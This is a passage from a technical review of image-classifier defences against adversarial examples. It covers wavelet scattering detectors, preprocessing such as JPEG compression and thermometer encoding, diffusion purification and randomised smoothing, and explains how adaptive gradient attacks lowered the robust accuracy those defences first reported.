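| Wavelet scattering, uniform noise | 46.12% | 24.84% | 39.88% |
| Ordinary layer, adversarial training | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |

Without noise, neither set of fixed features gave any real protection. An attacker can differentiate both, so these experiments test hand-crafted features more fairly than the PGD test of SIFT-Graph did. The Gabor result is also relevant to edge detectors, because a Gabor filter does much the same job as a Sobel filter.

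The noise doesn't fully explain the robustness either. When Su and Kempe combined the neuron-like noise with fixed random filters, accuracy under PGD was 0.07%. Wavelet scattering with uniform noise did far better, and they consider its robustness genuine. However, it lowered clean accuracy by 30 points, and its 24.84% accuracy under attack may still be an overestimate. AutoAttack should be stronger than PGD, but it did less damage on both noisy systems, evidently because the noise interfered with it. Ten noise draws may also be too few to give PGD a good average gradient.

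Two other studies tested filters of this kind with gradient attacks. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) reports that networks with Gabor layers were more robust under PGD than the original networks, with similar clean accuracy. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception* (2026) puts a simplified model of the eye's light-sensitive cells in front of three convolutional networks and reports better results than adversarial training under FGSM and PGD. Both attacks follow the gradient of the loss, although the paper calls them "essentially different". If the filter obscures that gradient, both will fail, so such an unusual result needs to be confirmed with BPDA and Square Attack.

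### Wavelet scattering as a detector

Fixed features can also help detect adversarial examples. In *On the adversarial robustness of hand-crafted features*, Xue, Wu and Abhayaratne (2025) compare the robustness of an image's wavelet scattering features with that of a deep network's features, and turn the difference into an Adversarial Awareness Score. On ImageNet, a detector based on this score averaged 87.28% accuracy across several types of attack.

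Xue and colleagues mention no attacker who knows about the detector when they summarise these results. An attack aimed only at the deep network has no reason to disturb the scattering features, so a difference between the two is to be expected. An attacker who knew about the detector would try to change the label and keep the score low at the same time, for example by maximising

L(x′, y) − λ · A(x′)

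where A is the score and λ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding detection. Wavelet scattering consists of filters, absolute values and averages, so its gradient is available for this search. Su and Kempe's result of 0.04% shows how easily an attacker can mislead a classifier that depends on scattering features, although fooling the classifier and the detector together is harder.

With an accuracy of 87.28%, the detector would also raise many false alarms in ordinary use. If it is equally accurate on clean and attacked images, and one image in a thousand has been attacked, fewer than 1% of the images it flags will be adversarial.

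Xue and colleagues also use the score during training to decide how strongly to penalise the network for reacting sharply to small pixel changes. They report that this improves robustness and preserves clean accuracy. The score affects only training, so a tester can attack the finished network directly with PGD. Xue (2025), in *Making Deep Learning Robust to Real-World Adversarial Examples*, builds scattering features into classifiers, including one for CT and MRI scans, and reports better resistance to a wide range of attacks. To attack these classifiers with PGD, a tester also has to compute the gradient through the scattering features.

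## What happened to other preprocessing defences?

Many preprocessing defences turn the image into another image instead of a set of features. They compress, blur or redraw it, or round its pixel values, then pass the result to an ordinary classifier. These steps are meant to remove the attacker's changes. Researchers have tested these defences more thoroughly than edge maps or SIFT, and accuracy under attack has usually fallen well below the figure first reported.

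### The 2018 conference defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and five of those changed the image before classifying it. The table covers four of these five, and both columns show accuracy under attack.

| Defence | Dataset | Designers' figure | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
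| Compressing, rounding or rebuilding the image | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The first row covers five transformations. Cropping and rescaling, JPEG compression, and bit-depth reduction (rounding colour values to fewer levels) are familiar operations. The other two, total variation minimisation and image quilting, rebuild the image. Total variation minimisation drops pixels at random and fills the gaps as smoothly as possible. Image quilting replaces small patches with patches from clean images.

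JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction return an image close to the original, so Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with the identity function. For random cropping, they averaged the gradient over many random crops. Total variation minimisation and quilting needed both techniques. Against the strongest of these defences, the attack made the classifier output the target label on every image, at the smallest perturbation limit the designers had considered. The attack works against quilting even though the classifier sees patches from clean images, because the attacker's pixels still influence which patches the program selects.

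Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The designers wanted to break the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Their own attack, which searched over the codes, left 50% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 8/255. Athalye and colleagues replaced each step with a ramp when computing the gradient, which reduced accuracy to 1% at about half that limit and 0% at the full limit. An attacker can still change many of the codes because ten levels have nine thresholds, and if pixel values are spread evenly, about 56% of them lie within 8/255 of a threshold.

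The designers also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack. The stronger attack cut this to 30%, while adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%. The encoding made the result worse because the network had trained on examples from the weaker attack and had not learned to resist a better one. The designers' own results had shown a sign of gradient masking, because adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, much lower than the white-box attack did.

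PixelDefend replaces each input with a similar image that is more probable according to a generative model, which has learned what typical images look like. Its designers dismissed attacking the whole system because they thought it would take too much computation and be prone to vanishing gradients. BPDA avoided both problems. Athalye and colleagues found that combining PixelDefend with adversarial training was no more robust than adversarial training alone.

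The fifth preprocessing defence, Defense-GAN, was the only one that Athalye and colleagues defeated just partially. It replaces each MNIST digit with the closest digit that an image generator can produce. Their attack succeeded 45% of the time. However, they also found adversarial examples among the images the generator can produce. A perfect version of the defence would leave such an image unchanged, so the remaining robustness came from flaws in the search for the closest digit.

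The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, and the other kept 15% against perturbations about half that size.

### Adding randomness

Later designers added randomness to preprocessing to make it less predictable. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues repeated earlier attacks on these defences without averaging over random draws, and found that attacks on many of them hardly needed the averaging. Against random resizing and padding, the original attack had computed 30,000 gradients per image, but plain PGD succeeded on every image with 200 gradients each. Each PGD step uses a new random draw, so taking many small steps already averages out some of the randomness.

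Stronger randomness causes a different problem. The classifier makes mistakes on the transformed images, so the defender retrains it on them, and the classifier learns to ignore the transformation. Gao and colleagues analyse this with a model in which an image is a single number. The numbers for the two classes follow bell curves centred on −1 and +1, with a standard deviation of 1, and the best classifier checks the sign. The defence adds a random number with an average of 1. If that number also has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker's budget is 0.5, their formulas give these results:

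| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that survive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where the random shift helps until the defender retrains the classifier and takes a vote. But robust accuracy in the usual sense is never higher than the undefended classifier's. The random shift makes the classifier misclassify more clean images, so the attacker has fewer correct answers to change. The undefended classifier is already the best possible one in this model, so the example doesn't rule out a benefit for real networks.

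Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with BaRT, a defence that draws on 25 kinds of random transformation. In their tests, with up to six transformations on ten ImageNet classes, retraining raised clean accuracy above 90% but also let the attack they used succeed on nearly every image. They say it had taken three years before Sitawarin and colleagues broke BaRT with a complicated adaptive attack.

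### JPEG and noise in recent tests

Simple transformations still fail when the attacker takes them into account. In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which a small model answers if it is confident and otherwise sends the image to a larger model in the cloud. Their attack lowers the small model's confidence to overload the cloud service. They attacked CIFAR-100 images with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and tested twelve preprocessing settings in front of the small model, including JPEG compression, rounding, noise, a median filter and random resizing.

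Without an attack, the system sent 46.3% of images to the cloud. Under an attack that ignored the preprocessing, the best setting, heavy JPEG compression, limited that share to 85.6%. Once the attack included the preprocessing, at least 99.8% of images went to the cloud under every setting. The preprocessing also lowered the small model's clean accuracy by up to 6.1 percentage points. Reducing a model's confidence may be easier than changing its label, so these percentages don't apply directly to ordinary classification.

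*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) describes a similar test with AI agents that read shopping pages as images. Under attacks that did not account for the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. Attacks designed for each defence reduced accuracy to 8.3% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, but the drops are much larger than the margins of error.

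### Diffusion purification

A more ambitious approach cleans the image with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise step by step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, called their version DiffPure. It first mixes the image x with random noise z:

x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. A smaller α means more noise, which hides more of the attacker's changes but also more of the picture. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Nie and colleagues reported 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy. The best adversarially trained network of the same design that used no extra training data had 65.24% robust accuracy.

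DiffPure's steps are differentiable, but there are so many that storing the intermediate results for the chain rule takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues therefore used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards and introduces numerical errors. They also tested a version with far less randomness, which had similar clean accuracy but only 39.86% robust accuracy. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier, but it could equally mean that randomness made this attack fail.

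Later tests support the second explanation. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed the gradient through a version of the purifier with fewer denoising steps. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used exact gradients, and so did Du, Hill and Cai (2026) in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. Their method saves only the image after each denoising step and recomputes the other intermediate values when working backwards. This roughly doubles the running time but keeps memory use constant.

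| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Gradient | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened purifier | 46.84% |
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | Exact | 55.96% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | 41.76% |
| Du and colleagues | BPDA | 86.08% |

The last row shows that BPDA can be a very weak attack. BPDA with the identity function as a stand-in works well against JPEG compression, but a diffusion model redraws much of the image's fine detail, and a crude stand-in misses information in the model's real gradient. Surviving BPDA is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the stand-in is good. Lee and Kim also found that AutoAttack, the usual standard, left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy, almost 17 points more than PGD with averaged gradients did.

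Other purifiers lost even more accuracy. In tests by Lee and Kim, a related diffusion method called GDMP fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%, and DISCO, which doesn't use diffusion, fell from 47.18% to 0%. Du and colleagues attacked a purifier that runs 1,500 small random steps guided by a learned energy function, and its accuracy was 6.08%, compared with the original 54.90%.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue in *DiffBreak* that the attack works by manipulating the diffusion model itself. The model is a neural network with its own weaknesses, so an attacker can make it generate details that lead to a wrong label. The learned edge detectors RCF and HED were easy to attack for a similar reason.

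Kassis and colleagues also object to judging each attacked image by a single random purification. If an image has a 10% chance of causing an error each time, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. When they counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications led to an error, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. This measure makes sense for a spam filter that allows unlimited attempts. Du and colleagues combined 50 purifications of each image into one prediction, so their 41.76% measures something different. Kassis and colleagues found that a majority vote over several purifications helps only partly.

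Their strongest attack makes smooth changes that spread over many neighbouring pixels, and it reduced accuracy to about 0% even with a majority vote. The attack limits how different the picture looks rather than how much each pixel changes, so this result isn't comparable with those at 8/255. *TARO* (2026) also reports 0.0% accuracy for two standard purifiers under this attack, and proposes a new purifier that kept substantially more accuracy. That test used only 64 images, and given the history of earlier purifiers, it seems wise to wait for other researchers to attack the new one before relying on it.

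An attacker may not need to know which purifier the defender uses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that adversarial examples made at 4/255 for one diffusion purifier also worked against others. DiffPure visibly altered these images but did not remove the adversarial effect.

Some of DiffPure's robustness did survive. Nie and colleagues had also tested it against perturbations with a length of at most 0.5, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. They reported 78.58% accuracy. Lee and Kim measured 79.45%, and Du and colleagues measured 77.65% with exact gradients, about the same as the best adversarially trained network of that design without extra data. This limit allows much less total change than a limit of 8/255 per value, which permits a length of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, more than three times as much. DiffPure's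 noise seems able to drown out these smaller perturbations.

### A disputed multi-scale defence

In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed combining predictions from several resolutions of the same image. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) soon re-evaluated the defence. A 2025 note described implementation errors in recent adaptive attacks on defences of this kind, so attack code needs checking too.

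### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also adds noise, but its guarantee comes from a proof rather than from failed attacks. It makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy, classifies them all, and returns the most common label.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that no change shorter than R can alter the result of the vote, where

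R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A, so the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The two-class version is easiest to explain. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and an attacker who changes the image by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. The two clouds overlap, so the share of copies labelled "cat" can't drop suddenly. It drops fastest if the classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to δ. In that worst case, the boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from the original image, and the attack moves the image ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations towards it. The probability of "cat" is therefore at least

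Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This stays above one half, and "cat" wins the vote, as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. With σ = 0.5, the two-class formula gives these guarantees:

| Share of noisy copies with the winning label | Guaranteed radius R |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 1.16 |
| 99.9% | 1.55 |

The defender has to estimate p_A from a sample, and a larger guaranteed radius requires a larger sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises to about 1.9. Kassis and colleagues cite the thousands of samples per image as one reason certified versions of diffusion purification are impractical. The classifier must also label very noisy images correctly, which usually lowers its accuracy on clean images.

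The guarantee is also small when expressed as a limit per pixel. Changing each of n values by ε produces a total change of length ε√n. For a 224 by 224 colour image, a radius of 0.5 therefore covers changing every value by only about a third of one 8-bit step. Changing every value by 8/255 produces a length of about 12, far outside the radii in the table, so attacks of that size can succeed without contradicting the proof. Gao and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5 under that limit and made it output their target label on 40.3% of images.

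The proof holds for any classifier, including one that uses edge maps or SIFT. A defender could add noise to copies of the photograph, classify the Canny edges of each copy and take a vote. But edge detectors are sensitive to noise. With σ = 0.25, the random error in a Sobel response has a standard deviation of 0.87 before any blurring, compared with a response of 2.4 for the strong edge in the earlier example. If the edge-based classifier often gives different answers for the noisy copies, the guaranteed radius will be small or zero.

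### Attackers who can only send queries

Preprocessing can slow down an attacker who doesn't know about it. Suppose a system rounds each colour value to one of eight levels, and pixel values are spread evenly. If a query attack changes the values by 1/255, only about 3% of them cross a rounding threshold. The other changes don't affect the classifier, so the attacker uses many queries to learn very little.

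An attacker who knows about the rounding can avoid this waste by working with the rounded image and changing only the values that the budget can push across a threshold. A budget of 8/255 is enough for about 44% of the values. Similarly, if the system shrinks a photograph from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 224 by 224, the attacker can search over 150,528 values instead of three million, then construct a large photograph that shrinks to the result. In both cases, the set of adversarial examples stays the same and only the effort of finding one changes.

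Gao and colleagues likewise conclude that random preprocessing makes attacks harder when the attacker has few queries and knows little about the transformation. The randomness makes the system's answers noisy, so it is harder to find an image that fools the system consistently. But they note that an attacker may work out the preprocessing from those answers and then simulate it on another computer, unless the defender keeps changing it. Preprocessing can give some protection to a service that limits queries, but it doesn't raise the service's robust accuracy.

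### Adversarial training as the yardstick

By 2022, adversarial training had improved considerably on its 2018 result of 47%. In a comparison by Nie and colleagues that year, the best large adversarially trained network, which used extra training data, was 92.23% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 68.56% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255. AutoAttack is better suited to testing these networks than to testing DiffPure, because they have neither random steps nor missing gradients.

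By this standard, Sun and colleagues compared their edge systems with a modest baseline, an adversarially trained network that scored 44%. EdgeNetRob scored lower than that network.

The next table compares diffusion purification with the best networks of the same designs that were adversarially trained without extra data. The last column gives the results Du and colleagues obtained with exact gradients.

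| Dataset, network and budget | Adversarial training | DiffPure, original figure | DiffPure, exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 | 65.24% | 70.64% | 41.76% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 4/255 | 37.89% | 40.93% | 22% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2, 4/255 | 39.25% | 44.39% | 34% |

DiffPure originally led in all three comparisons but now trails in each. The last gap is uncertain because Du and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, which gives a margin of error of about nine points.

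Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. In another comparison by Nie and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network trained on per-pixel changes was 49.0% accurate against such changes but only 4.8% against an attack that slightly bends the image. DiffPure, which isn't trained on any attack, scored 55.0% against the bending attack. Nie and colleagues obtained that figure with the adjoint method, so it may also be too high.
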